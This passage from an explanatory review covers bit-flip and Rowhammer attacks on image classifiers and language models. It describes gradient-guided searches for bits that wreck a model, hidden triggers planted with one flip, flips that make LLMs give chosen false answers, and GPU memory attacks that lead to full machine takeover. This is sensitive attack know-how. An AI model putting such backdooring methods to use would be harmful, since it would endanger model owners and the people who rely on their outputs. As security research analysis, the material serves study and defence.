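| Qwen2.5-7B | 8-bit | 1 | 63% | 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | BF16 | 1 | 77% | 0% | 40 |
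| Qwen3-14B | 8-bit | 1 | 79% | 8% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BF16 | 1 | 68% | 0% | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8-bit | 1 | 69% | 0% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | BF16 | 1 | 72% | 0% | 22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8-bit | 5 | 64% | 4% | 0 |

In the 8-bit rows, the attacker could flip bits only in the 8-bit integers. When Guo and colleagues also allowed flips in the few numbers that stay in 16-bit form after quantisation, a single flip took the quantised Gemma from 73% to 0%. Quantisation therefore protects a model less than a reader would infer from the 8-bit rows.

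The last column matters because an attacker with 52 suitable bits is more likely to find one in a weak memory cell than an attacker with two.

Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs, each tested on only 100 questions. With so few questions, the baseline can vary considerably, and the same quantised Gemma scored 64% before one attack and 73% before another. But the drops after the attacks are far too large to be noise, and they also appeared on tests that the search hadn't used. Flips chosen with MMLU questions cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 89% to 0% on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and from 23% to 0% on school arithmetic problems.

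A model can score 0%, which is worse than guessing, because Guo and colleagues count an answer only if it exactly matches the reference, so gibberish gets no credit. The score doesn't show that the model is systematically choosing wrong answers. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) acknowledge in *TFL* that GenBFA and *SBFA* typically make a model produce nonsense that users easily notice. The doctors at the hospital would probably stop using a letter-writing model in that state within minutes.

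Other attackers search for bits whose flips cause damage that is harder to notice or costs the owner money. *SilentStriker* aims to make a model's answers wrong while keeping its language fluent. In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four flips made models write until they reached the 2,048-token limit on more than 90% of prompts, which wastes the owner's computing time. For Llama 3 8B, four sample prompts were enough to choose flips that had this effect on all 100 test prompts.

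### The single-bit study of October 2025

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes some of the most dramatic claims about single flips. The researchers studied DeepSeek and Qwen models in .gguf, a format that packs a quantised model into one file. Their program estimates how far each flip would shift the model's output probabilities on sample prompts, discards bits with small gradients and ranks the rest. They report that one flip in a real machine's memory cut the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion weights in a 4-bit format, from 73.5% to 0%.

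The details are less convincing than the paper's main claim. The hardware section illustrates the damage with sample replies and gives no accuracy scores. In a separate offline experiment, average accuracy was 5.2% after flipping bits chosen to produce harmful replies and 57.3% after flipping randomly chosen bits. The paper attributes this to single flips but describes the set-up in units of 500 flips. The text also attributes one result to the output layer, while the accompanying table lists that result under a different part of the model.

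Yan and colleagues conclude that larger models withstand flips better. With 5,000 flips, accuracy fell to 4.8% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and to 58.4% for one with 70 billion. Guo and colleagues found no clear link between model size and vulnerability to single flips. In BF16, 53 of the 100 candidates could ruin Qwen3-1.7B, 15 could ruin Qwen3-4B and 40 could ruin Qwen3-14B. Both findings could be right, since a larger model may withstand scattered flips better and still have a few bits that can each ruin it.

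The paper also reports that 5,000 flips left a 7-billion-weight model with an accuracy of 15.3%, whereas Liu and Chen's models of that size usually survived more than 15 million random flips. This may be because Liu and Chen flipped bits only in 8-bit weights, while a .gguf file also contains scale factors, each of which affects a whole group of weights. *SBFA* is the better evidence for single-flip attacks on language models because it reports results for each model and format.

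### Why one weight can matter among billions

A weight does nothing until the model multiplies it by an input, so the error from a flip is the change in the weight times that input:

$$\Delta y = x \cdot \Delta w$$

In a language model, some of these inputs are far larger than the rest. Liu and Chen traced several failures of OPT-125M, a small language model, to individual bits. The affected weights all multiplied the same input, number 706 in its layer. That input reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip that changes a weight by 2.56 causes an error of about 15 when the input is 6, but at most about 0.5 when the input is between −0.2 and 0.2.

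Later layers can then spread the error. Most language models repeatedly rescale the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, to keep its overall size steady. Suppose the list is (1, 1, 1, 1) and an error turns the last number into 100. Rescaling divides everything by about 50, which leaves roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2). The three correct numbers are now close to zero, even though the weights that produced them were undamaged.

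The damage also affects every answer, because a language model uses nearly all its weights for each token it produces. A wrong token becomes part of the text the model continues, which can lead to more errors. The billions of intact weights don't correct the damaged one, because the model was never trained with such an error.

If unusually large inputs are the cause, the fatal bits should cluster where those inputs occur, and some evidence suggests they do. In Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues found many of them in one part of the second layer. Almalky and colleagues measured how much each layer of Llama 2 7B changed the spread of the numbers passing through it, which they use as a sign of extreme values. The second layer stood out there too. In Gemma 3 12B, the fatal bits clustered deeper, in the layers numbered 11 to 17. Protecting only the part where the bits cluster may not be enough.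 When Guo and colleagues excluded the vulnerable part of Llama's second layer, their search found 18 other fatal flips, mostly in the first layer.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern, but for partly different reasons. Rakin and colleagues allowed the attacker 20 flips in a single layer of VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10. Flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing, while flips in the last layer left it at 85%. An error in the first layer passes through all the others and can grow on the way. A convolutional layer also applies the same weights to every patch of the image, so one bad weight distorts the output across the whole image. In ResNets, however, the most damaging flips were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

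### How reliably does a single flip work?

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, give reason to doubt that every language model can be ruined by flipping one bit. They used several search methods to choose 64 bits in each of three models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. They then flipped the bits one at a time in software, restoring the model after each test. The table shows how many of each model's 64 flips raised its perplexity, which started between 8 and 14, to 1,000 or more.

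| Search method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBFA's | 61 | 48 | 0 |
| Rakin and colleagues' | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Two methods that used the weights but no real text did poorly, finding at most five such flips in any model. An attacker therefore benefits from some sample text as well as the weights, though ordinary public text is enough.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2019 search, which chooses each bit assuming the earlier flips are already in place. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the method from *SBFA*, which was designed for single flips, and they flipped bits only in 8-bit weights. Their results show that the success of single-flip attacks depends heavily on the model and the search method, but they don't contradict the successes in *SBFA*.

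The reported damage depends heavily on how answers are scored. After nearly all of the 64 flips that GenBFA's method chose in Llama 2 7B, at least 90% of the model's answers to MMLU questions weren't one of the four permitted letters. Yet its accuracy, which was 47% before the attack, mostly fell by less than half. The scoring apparently compared only the four letters, so a wrecked model could still get about 25% by chance. Under the exact-match rule in *SBFA*, the same model would have scored close to zero.

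Gemma was the most resistant family in both studies, at least when the attacker could flip only 8-bit weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that its extreme inputs may differ from those of other models, but they haven't tested this. An attacker with the stolen weights doesn't need to know the reason, because they can run the search on the copy to find out whether that model has a fatal bit.

Except in the hardware experiment by Yan and colleagues, the bits in these language-model studies were flipped in software. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) describes such searches as studies under "ideal bit targeting", meaning the attacker can flip exactly the bits they choose. In a real machine, the most damaging bit may sit in a memory cell that Rowhammer can't flip.

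## Can a few flipped bits make a model give the answers the attacker wants?

A few flipped bits can make a model give the answers the attacker wants, at least when the attacker can flip exactly the bits they choose. The attacker runs the same gradient-guided search on the stolen copy, but with a loss that rewards a particular wrong answer and penalises damage to everything else. Researchers have planted a trojan in an image classifier with a single flip, and made language models give a chosen false answer to a question with 3 to 14 flips. The trojans barely changed the classifiers' other answers, but the language models probably lost some general knowledge.

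### A loss with two goals

An untargeted attacker looks for flips that raise the loss on ordinary inputs. A targeted attacker looks for flips that lower this one:

$$\mathcal{L}(f_{\hat{\theta}}(x_{\text{chosen}}), t) + \mathcal{L}(f_{\hat{\theta}}(x_{\text{other}}), y)$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ denotes the weights after the flips, $x_{\text{chosen}}$ the inputs the attacker wants to control, and $t$ the answer the attacker wants. The other inputs are $x_{\text{other}}$, with correct answers $y$. The first term shrinks as the model gets closer to answering $t$ for the chosen inputs. The second term stays small only while the model still answers the other inputs correctly, so it penalizes flips that would expose the attack.

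Suppose the two terms start at 8 and 0.5. One flip would lower the first to 1 but raise the second to 6, for a total of 7. Another would lower the first only to 4 but raise the second only to 0.7, for a total of 4.7. An attacker who minimized only the first term would choose the more destructive flip. If they minimized the total instead, they would choose the less destructive one and then look for another to add to it.

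### Turning hens into geese

*T-BFA* introduced this approach for 8-bit classifiers in 2020. In its main ImageNet test, the researchers tried to make three networks label every hen as a goose. They chose the flips using 25 photographs of hens, plus 25 of other things when they used the second term. They then checked the result on 25 different photographs of hens. The table gives averages over three runs.

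| Network | Accuracy before | First term only: accuracy after / flips | Both terms: accuracy after / flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 32.1% / 17 | 59.5% / 27 |
| ResNet-34 | 75.5% | 23.7% / 9 | 58.3% / 40 |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 1.2% / 13 | 34.0% / 45 |

The attacks made the models classify every test image of a hen as a goose, except that the two-term attack on MobileNetV2 appears to have missed one of 75. The second term preserved a good deal of accuracy but required more flips, although the number of flips varied widely between runs.

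Even so, the side effects were large. Hens make up only 0.1% of the test images, so mislabelling all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. ResNet-18 lost almost ten points, nearly all from errors on images the attacker was not targeting. The researchers argue that larger networks leave more room to satisfy both goals. This fits the poor result for MobileNetV2, the smallest of the three, but ResNet-34 lost more accuracy than ResNet-18, which has about half as many weights.

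The attack also affects every picture of a hen, because it depends on what the picture shows. The same attack on the hospital's classifier would make it miss every tumour, and a doctor who knew that some of the patients were ill would soon notice.

### Hidden triggers

A trojan avoids this problem by making the chosen inputs rare. The attacker designs a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner of the picture, and adds it to an image $x$ like this:

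$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

The pattern is $\Delta$, and the mask $m$ is 1 for pixels the pattern covers and 0 for the rest. In the two-term loss, $x_{\text{chosen}}$ now means any image with the trigger added, and $x_{\text{other}}$ means the same image without it. After a successful attack, the hospital's classifier finds tumours as usual, except in scans that carry the pattern.

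Attackers can plant trojans by tampering with a model's training, but someone who steals the model after training has to change the finished weights. An early attack of this kind, TBT, needed many flips. In *T-BFA*'s tests on an 8-bit ResNet-20, it took 199 flips to send 94% of triggered images to the chosen class, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92% to 82%.

TBT and several later attacks changed only the network's last layer. In *Deep-TROJ*, Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues saw this as a weakness, since a defender would need to inspect or retrain only that layer. Their 2024 attack could reach any layer. It flips bits in the records of where the weights sit in memory, rather than in the weights themselves, so that the model reads one block of 128 weights in place of another. The attacker can only substitute blocks that the model already contains, so the method searches for useful blocks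 and the trigger together. The researchers tested it on fifteen architectures, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

### One flip and a trigger made to fit

Flipping a hundred chosen bits in a real machine is very difficult, because each one has to sit in a weak memory cell. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security conference, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that flips only one bit. OneFlip targets full-precision models, which store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number.

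As in the 16-bit formats, the effect depends on which bit flips. In an example from Li and colleagues, a single flip can turn a weight of 0.75 into −0.75, 0.875, 1.5 or about 2.5 × 10³⁸. The last would wreck the model, while 0.875 is too close to the original value to be of much use. OneFlip looks for a flip like the one from 0.75 to 1.5, which is large enough to exploit but small enough to leave ordinary answers unchanged.

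The weight has to be in the last layer. By that stage, the network has reduced the picture to a list of numbers, called features. Each weight in the layer connects one feature to the score of one class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The attacker picks a weight connected to the score of the class they want.

Suppose the weight connects some feature to the hospital's "no tumour" class. On an ordinary scan the feature is small, say 0.1, so the flip raises its contribution to the score from 0.075 to 0.15, and the diagnosis almost never changes. The attacker then designs a trigger that raises this feature to 10. On a triggered scan, the flip increases the contribution from 7.5 to 15. If that scan shows a tumour, and the "tumour" score is 12 while the other features add nothing to "no tumour", the flip changes the classifier's answer from "tumour" to "no tumour".

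The attacker finds the trigger by adjusting its pixels on the stolen copy, again trying to make the feature large while keeping the pattern hard to see. Many earlier attacks fixed the trigger first and then searched for bits that would make the model respond to it. Li and colleagues choose the bits first and then fit the trigger to them. This order is probably much of the reason their attack needs fewer flips, because the attacker can change the trigger's pixels at will but has to flip every extra bit in someone else's machine.

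Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the traffic signs of GTSRB. The models were three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. On average, the attack made the models assign 99.6% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%, which would mean about six extra mistakes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

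Quantisation doesn't appear to prevent such attacks. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (ICCV 2025) describes a way to plant a trojan in a quantised classifier by flipping a single bit. On average, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time and didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

### Fluent but wrong

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so an attacker first has to decide what counts as a wrong answer. The usual untargeted search makes the correct words less likely, which also makes the text less fluent. These effects are hard to separate because perplexity, the standard model-based measure of fluency, is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises whenever the loss does.

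*SilentStriker* is still an untargeted attack, since the attacker doesn't choose the false answers, but it borrows the two-term idea to keep the text readable. The attacker asks the undamaged model a question and collects the important words in its reply, leaving out words like "the" and "of". For a question about the tallest mountain, these might include "Everest" and "Himalayas". The search then looks for flips that lower

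$$\Big( \sum_{i} \sum_{k \in K} p(k \mid x, i) \Big)^2 + \text{perplexity}$$

where $K$ is the set of important tokens and $p(k \mid x, i)$ is the probability that the model gives token $k$ at position $i$ of its reply to question $x$. The first term discourages the right words, and the second discourages gibberish. Two simple questions were enough to guide the search.

The researchers flipped 50 bits in an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on school arithmetic problems. GPT-4o scored how natural the replies sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers also removed each term in turn to see what it contributed.

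| Search | Arithmetic accuracy | Naturalness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| Both terms | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Without the perplexity term | 0.0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| Without the important-words term | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14.1 |

The attack had similar effects on four other models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. In 4-bit versions, it took 100 flips.

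But the naturalness scores make the attack look better than it is. The researchers told GPT-4o to be lenient, and allowed a score of 60 to 80 even for meaningless text if some words or phrases were recognisable. Perplexity also tripled. The paper's samples are mixed. The damaged model named Mauna Kea as the tallest mountain in the world, which sounds like an ordinary mistake. But when asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was looking for a simple answer of around three numbers. Doctors who got replies like that from the hospital's letter-writing model would notice that something was wrong with it.

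### Choosing a language model's answer

In February 2026, Guo and colleagues published *TFL*, which they describe as the first bit-flip attack to make a language model give chosen answers to selected questions. They used two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the world's highest mountain. They tried to change the first answer from George Washington to John Adams or William Henry Harrison, depending on the model, and the second from Mount Everest to Mount Chimborazo.

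The search starts with the 100 flips that score best under the method from *SBFA*, using a loss that rewards only the tokens of the false answer. It then tests each flip on the copy and calculates the flip's net benefit, which is the percentage by which the flip reduces the loss for the false answer minus the percentage by which it reduces the model's accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions. A flip that cuts the loss by 50% and accuracy by 10% has a net benefit of 40 points, so the attacker prefers it to a flip that cuts the loss by 60% and accuracy by 50%, which has a net benefit of only 10.

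Without this check, the attack can destroy the model before producing the false answers. When Guo and colleagues searched all the layers of a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model without it, they failed to get the false answers in 50 flips, and the model's score on trivia questions dropped to 3%. With the check, nine flips were enough and the score was 51%. The check doesn't always prevent the damage, though. When they used it in a search of all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, four flips produced the false answers but left the model unable to solve any of the arithmetic problems.

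Guo and colleagues' main results come from flipping bits only in the last layer, where the damage was usually smaller. Both false answers appeared in all three models, in 8-bit and BF16 formats. They don't report pre-attack scores, so the ones in the table come from *SilentStriker*, which tested 8-bit versions of the same models.

| Model (8-bit) | Flips | Reading comprehension: before / after | Arithmetic: before / after | Trivia: before / after |
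|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 49% / 56% | 66% / 65% | 75% / 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 68% / 76% | 76% / 81% | 71% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 65% / 62% | 83% / 65% | 75% / 52% |

The two papers must have tested the models somewhat differently, because bit flips are unlikely to have improved reading comprehension. Guo and colleagues also switched off the DeepSeek model's step-by-step reasoning, which could explain its lower arithmetic score. But trivia scores are much lower in all three models, and other results in *TFL* suggest that the attack caused some of the loss. Qwen3-8B scored 62% on trivia after the three flips that changed only the mountain answer, but 49% after the one flip that changed only the president. Unless the mountain flips raised its score, the original model must have scored at least 62%, so the single president flip lowered the score by at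 least 13 points.

One likely reason is that the last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every possible token. A change to this layer that favours "William" after a question about the first president may also favour it after other questions about people. *TFL*'s claim that the attack does little harm to unrelated answers is therefore better supported for reading and arithmetic than for general knowledge questions, such as those about presidents or mountains.

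The false answers were also fairly easy to produce. Harrison was a president, and his first name was already among the 20 most likely tokens at that point in the reply. When Guo and colleagues tried "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" instead, it took 32 flips to make Qwen3-8B give both answers, and its trivia score fell to 32%. The losses they report imply that, before the attack, a typical token of "William Henry Harrison" had a probability of about 1 in 1,800, compared with about 1 in 5 million for "Sakiko". An attacker would probably find it easier to make the hospital's model recommend a wrong but plausible dose than to make it recommend something absurd.

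The attack was tested on only two questions, so the results don't establish how often it would work on others, or whether users would still get the false answer if they worded the question differently. The two questions were hard cases in one respect, since Qwen3-8B was more than 99.99% confident of both correct answers. Guo and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that bit flips can weaken a language model's safety training.

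### What would the owner notice?

Users soon notice when a model has collapsed into guessing or nonsense. *SilentStriker* is harder to spot from the style of the output, and a user who catches a false answer may take it for an ordinary language model mistake. But a short quiz with known answers would expose the attack immediately, because the model fails at nearly everything.

Overall accuracy can hide a targeted attack that has no trigger. If 50 of every 1,000 scans at the hospital show a tumour, a classifier that calls every patient healthy is still right 95% of the time. An owner who tracked only overall accuracy might think the classifier had become slightly worse, and would have to test it on known tumours to find that it missed them all. Similarly, a broad trivia test might show that the model attacked in *TFL* had changed, but only the targeted question would show what the attacker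 wanted.

A trojan like OneFlip could pass all of these tests. The classifier would still find the known tumours, and six extra mistakes in 10,000 are too few to raise suspicion. To expose the trojan, the owner would have to test an image with the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Comparing the running weights with a trusted copy is a more promising way to find the flip because it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

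### Cars and faces

According to the full headline of SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, the attack could make vehicles crash and facial recognition fail. Johnivan (2025), in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, adds medical devices. These reports follow the researchers' own examples. George Mason University (2025), where Li and colleagues work, opened its announcement with a car that runs a stop sign, then imagined a spy who passes for a chief executive.

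The experiments were much narrower. Li and colleagues attacked still-image classifiers. Of their four datasets, the closest to driving is GTSRB, which contains traffic signs, and none covers face recognition or medical imaging. *T-BFA* had also used a misread stop sign to explain the danger in 2020, but its experiments included no traffic signs.

A real car would be harder to attack. The attacker would need to run a program on the car's own computer, and the trigger would have to work as a sticker seen from changing distances and angles and in different light. The car might also use maps or other sensors that don't depend on the attacked classifier. The attack could still be possible, but the 99.6% success rate was measured on image files, so it doesn't measure how often a car would miss a stop sign.

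SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' paper as concluding that "the practical risk remains low", because many companies keep their weights secret and the attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the model. But Qiang Zeng, who led the research, told SecurityWeek that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources who has the weights and can run a program on that machine. Someone who has stolen the weights already meets the first of these conditions.

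The attacker also has to get the trigger into the input. At the hospital, someone who could edit a patient's X-ray file might not need a trojan, because they could replace the scan with a healthy person's. A trojan would be more useful to someone who could reach only the patient, if a small object taped to the skin could show up on the scan and act as the trigger. Li and colleagues didn't test whether that would work.

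## Can the chosen bits be flipped in a real machine?

Choosing a bit is much easier than flipping it. Rowhammer works on only a small share of memory cells, so the chosen bit has to be stored in one of them, and each cell normally flips in only one direction. Researchers have still ruined image classifiers and planted a trojan by flipping bits in real memory. In 2026, several groups used Rowhammer on graphics processors to take control of the whole computer. An attacker with that much control may be able to rewrite a model's weights directly instead of flipping chosen bits.

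### Why most bits are out of reach

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, measured how rare the weak cells are. They hammered 128 megabytes of DDR3 memory and found 381,962 cells that flipped, about 0.036% of the total. The search took 94 minutes.

Memory chips differ greatly in how many weak cells they have, so an attacker has to search the victim's own machine for them. Operating systems allocate memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. Earlier researchers profiled 14 DDR3 chips, whose averages ranged from 1 to 29 weak cells per page. Tol and colleagues tested six newer DDR4 chips, whose averages ranged from 2 to 109.

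A cell can flip when its charge leaks away, so the direction of the flip depends on whether the cell uses charge to represent a 1 or a 0. If charge represents a 1, leakage turns the 1 into a 0, and in other cells it does the reverse. In the earlier search example, the attacker chose the top bit of a weight stored as −40. That bit is 1, so the attacker needs a cell that can flip from 1 to 0.

The weak cell must also be at the same position in its page of memory as the target bit is in its page of the model. The attacker can't change either position, but the system can load the model's page into any free part of memory. The attacker therefore needs to find a page of memory with a weak cell at the right position, then get the system to load the target page of weights there.

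Tol and colleagues estimated the chance that a suitable page exists. If there are $N$ pages of $S$ bits, each with $n$ weak cells, and the attacker needs to flip $k$ particular bits in the same page, the chance is roughly

$$1 - \left(1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{n-i}{S-i}\right)^{N}$$

For their 128 megabytes, $N$ is 32,768, and they set $n$ to 34. The chance is almost 100% for one bit, 3% for two and 0.003% for three. These figures are optimistic, because the total number of flips they found works out at about 12 per page rather than 34, which would lower the chance for two bits to about 0.4%. The calculation also counts every weak cell, although about half flip the wrong way. Searching more memory would improve the odds, but searching 16 gigabytes at the same speed would take more than eight days.

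### A trojan in real memory

An untargeted attacker can often work around these limits by trying another damaging bit when the best one doesn't lie on a weak cell. *DeepHammer* showed in 2020 that Rowhammer could destroy the accuracy of quantised classifiers in real memory.

Trojans are harder to insert. TBT, the early attack that took 199 flips in ResNet-20, changed only the last layer. That layer has 640 weights of 8 bits each, so its 640 bytes fit in a single page. All 20 chips averaged fewer than 110 weak cells per page, and the attacker would need 199, all in the right places and flipping in the right direction.

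Tol and colleagues built the physical limits into the search. Their program allowed at most one flip per page, so it spread the changes through the whole network, which for ResNet-20 is 2.2 million bits on about 67 pages. It adjusted the trigger at the same time as the weights. The program found a trojan that needed ten flips, and the researchers made those flips with Rowhammer while the network was in memory. According to their abstract, the damaged network classified over 89% of ordinary images correctly and assigned 92% of triggered images to the chosen class. The introduction gives these figures as 91% and 94%.

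The attacker needs the weights for this kind of search, because the changes have to fit the memory in the victim's machine. Rowhammer changes only the copy of the model in memory, so the trojan disappears when the system reloads the model, and an investigator who later checked the file on disk would find nothing wrong.

### The first flips on a graphics card

These experiments used a computer's main memory, but graphics processors have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They spent about 30 hours searching each of four banks, which are sections of memory that operate separately. They found eight weak cells in total, six that flipped from 0 to 1 and two that flipped from 1 to 0.

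The eight available bit flips were enough to ruin image classifiers. The researchers ran five well-known networks with 16-bit floating-point weights and tried four of the flips on each. Two hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and flipping that bit turns 0.1 into 6,552. One cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other cut it to 0.02%. The remaining two flips hit fraction bits and never changed a network's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

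The researchers left the choice of damaged weights to chance. They shifted the model to a random place in memory, hammered, measured the accuracy and tried again, up to 50 times for each flip, and reported the worst result. With one of the harmful flips, it took an average of eight attempts to destroy more than 99% of a network's accuracy. Random placement works well because nearly every weight has a 0 in the top exponent position. *Terminal Brain Damage*, a 2019 simulation study that Lin and colleagues cite, had found that flipping this bit to 1 does serious damage in almost half of a network's weights.

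The experiment therefore shows that Rowhammer can ruin a model on a real graphics card, but not that an attacker can hit a particular bit. An attack like OneFlip, which needs one specific change in the last layer, would have had little chance of working with eight known weak cells. In networks with 32-bit weights, none of the flips landed on a top exponent bit, and they did little damage.

The attack also required the card's error correction to be off and the attacker and victim to be taking turns on the same card, as customers of some cloud services do.

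### From one flip to the whole computer

In 2026, three groups instead targeted a graphics processor's page tables, which keep programs out of each other's data by recording where in physical memory each program's addresses point. If a flip changes an entry in the attacker's own tables, that entry may point to memory that the attacker's program isn't supposed to reach. The researchers arranged for the entry to point to another page table. The program could then edit that table to give itself access to anything in memory.

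One well-placed flip is enough for this, and it's easier to place than a flip in someone else's model because the tables belong to the attacker's own program.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used this approach to let an ordinary user's program read and write all of the memory on both the graphics card and the main computer. They also tested 25 cards and found that nearly all of the RTX A6000s were vulnerable with error correction off, which is the default setting. Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that another attack, GeForge, caused 1,171 bit flips on a cheaper card, the RTX 3060, and ended with a root shell, a command window with unlimited rights over the machine.

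Both attacks needed the computer's IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many Ubuntu systems leave the IOMMU off by default. It also describes GPUBreach, an attack that took over the machine with the IOMMU on.

In a graphics card's memory, weights are ordinary data, so a program that can read and write all of that memory should be able to copy and replace them. The attacker wouldn't need weak cells under the right weights, or need those cells to flip in a particular direction. Making TBT's 199 changes would be no harder than making one, and the attacker could replace the entire classifier with a version prepared on their own computer. Error correction wouldn't reveal the change, because the hardware calculates new check bits whenever a program writes to memory,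 and those bits would match the false weights.

An attacker who controlled the main computer could also alter the model's file on disk, so the changes would survive a restart. They might not have to steal the weights beforehand, since they could read them from the running machine.

An attacker with this much control could falsify a diagnosis without altering the classifier, but a trojan in the file could keep working after the hospital had cut off the attacker's access.

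### More flips, and what they do to error correction

Nvidia recommended switching on error correction to defend against the early attacks. The group that made GPUHammer then developed GPUThor, which causes far more flips by directing more of the memory accesses at the rows next to the target while still evading the card's built-in defence. They tested it on four workstation cards, searching four banks on each with error correction off.

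| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | 16-byte groups with two flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times as many flips comes from comparing GPUThor on the A5000, the most vulnerable card, with the original GPUHammer results on an A6000. When both methods were run on the same card, GPUThor produced from 143 times as many flips (on the A5000) to 2,602 times as many (on the A6000). With error correction off, GPUHammer's method needed 21.9 hours to take over a machine with an A6000, while GPUThor needed 1.1 minutes.

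Even at these rates, a particular bit in a model is hard to flip. On the A6000, about one cell in 75,000 flipped. *SBFA* found 52 bits in the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, any one of which could ruin the model if flipped. If the model were stored at a random place in the card's memory, the chance that any of the 52 lay on a cell that flips would be about 0.07%, and some of those cells would flip in the wrong direction. An attacker who can influence where the weights are stored would have a better chance.

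An attacker who only wants to wreck the model has much better odds, because its weights would cover about 1.7 million weak cells, and roughly 100,000 of those would hold a top exponent bit. The GPUThor experiments targeted page tables, so they didn't test either kind of attack on a model.

Error correction on these cards appears to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It corrects a single flip within each group and detects two. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip elsewhere in the group, in which case the hardware "corrects" a healthy bit and the program continues with false data.

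An attacker who wants to defeat it therefore needs several flips in the same small group. If $F$ flips fall at random among $M$ groups, the number of groups with two flips is roughly

$$\frac{F^2}{2M}$$

Four banks of the A6000 contain about 33.6 million groups. With GPUHammer's 22 flips, the chance of finding at least one double flip is about 1 in 140,000. With GPUThor's 57,247 flips, the formula predicts 49 double flips, close to the 53 actually found. The formula squares the number of flips, so ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many double flips. This explains why error correction completely stopped the earlier attacks but failed against a stronger one. Triple flips are much rarer. The four cards produced two, both on the A5000.

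### Attacking a card with error correction on

The GPUThor paper demonstrates a root shell with error correction enabled on only one card, the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports one on all four. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let the researchers switch error correction on. The double and triple flips on those cards suggest they would be vulnerable too, particularly the A5000, but nobody tested it.

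On the A6000, the researchers recorded 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it missed. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The paper reports about one error per hour, whereas CyberInsider (2026) and The Next Web report a reset about every two hours. Either rate would make the hospital's classifier unusable for long periods. This attack is much cruder than a trojan, and the staff would know at once that something was wrong.

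The researchers also took over the computer. They needed about four days to find suitable cells without crashing the card, and less than two minutes to gain access to all of its memory.

After detecting an error, the card keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds, and a program can use the corrupted data in that time. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for a takeover, but exploiting them worked only with the IOMMU off. With both protections on, the takeover depended on the one triple flip that the card had failed to detect.

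One such error proves that the two protections can fail together, but it is too few to estimate how often they would. The four banks make up only about 1% of the card's memory, so a patient attacker could probably find more such errors. However, searching each bank takes at least a day, and other cards might have fewer suitable cells. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had sole use of the card. That fits a user who wants to take over a computer they can already log in to, but it doesn't establish that the attack would work while another customer's model was using the same card.

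An administrator could also notice the attack. Most flips are single ones, which the card corrects and counts, so the error count would jump, although Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Errors the card detects but cannot correct are easier to notice, because the card retires the damaged row after each one and reports itself as faulty after the ninth in a single bank. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours.

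### Cards that didn't flip

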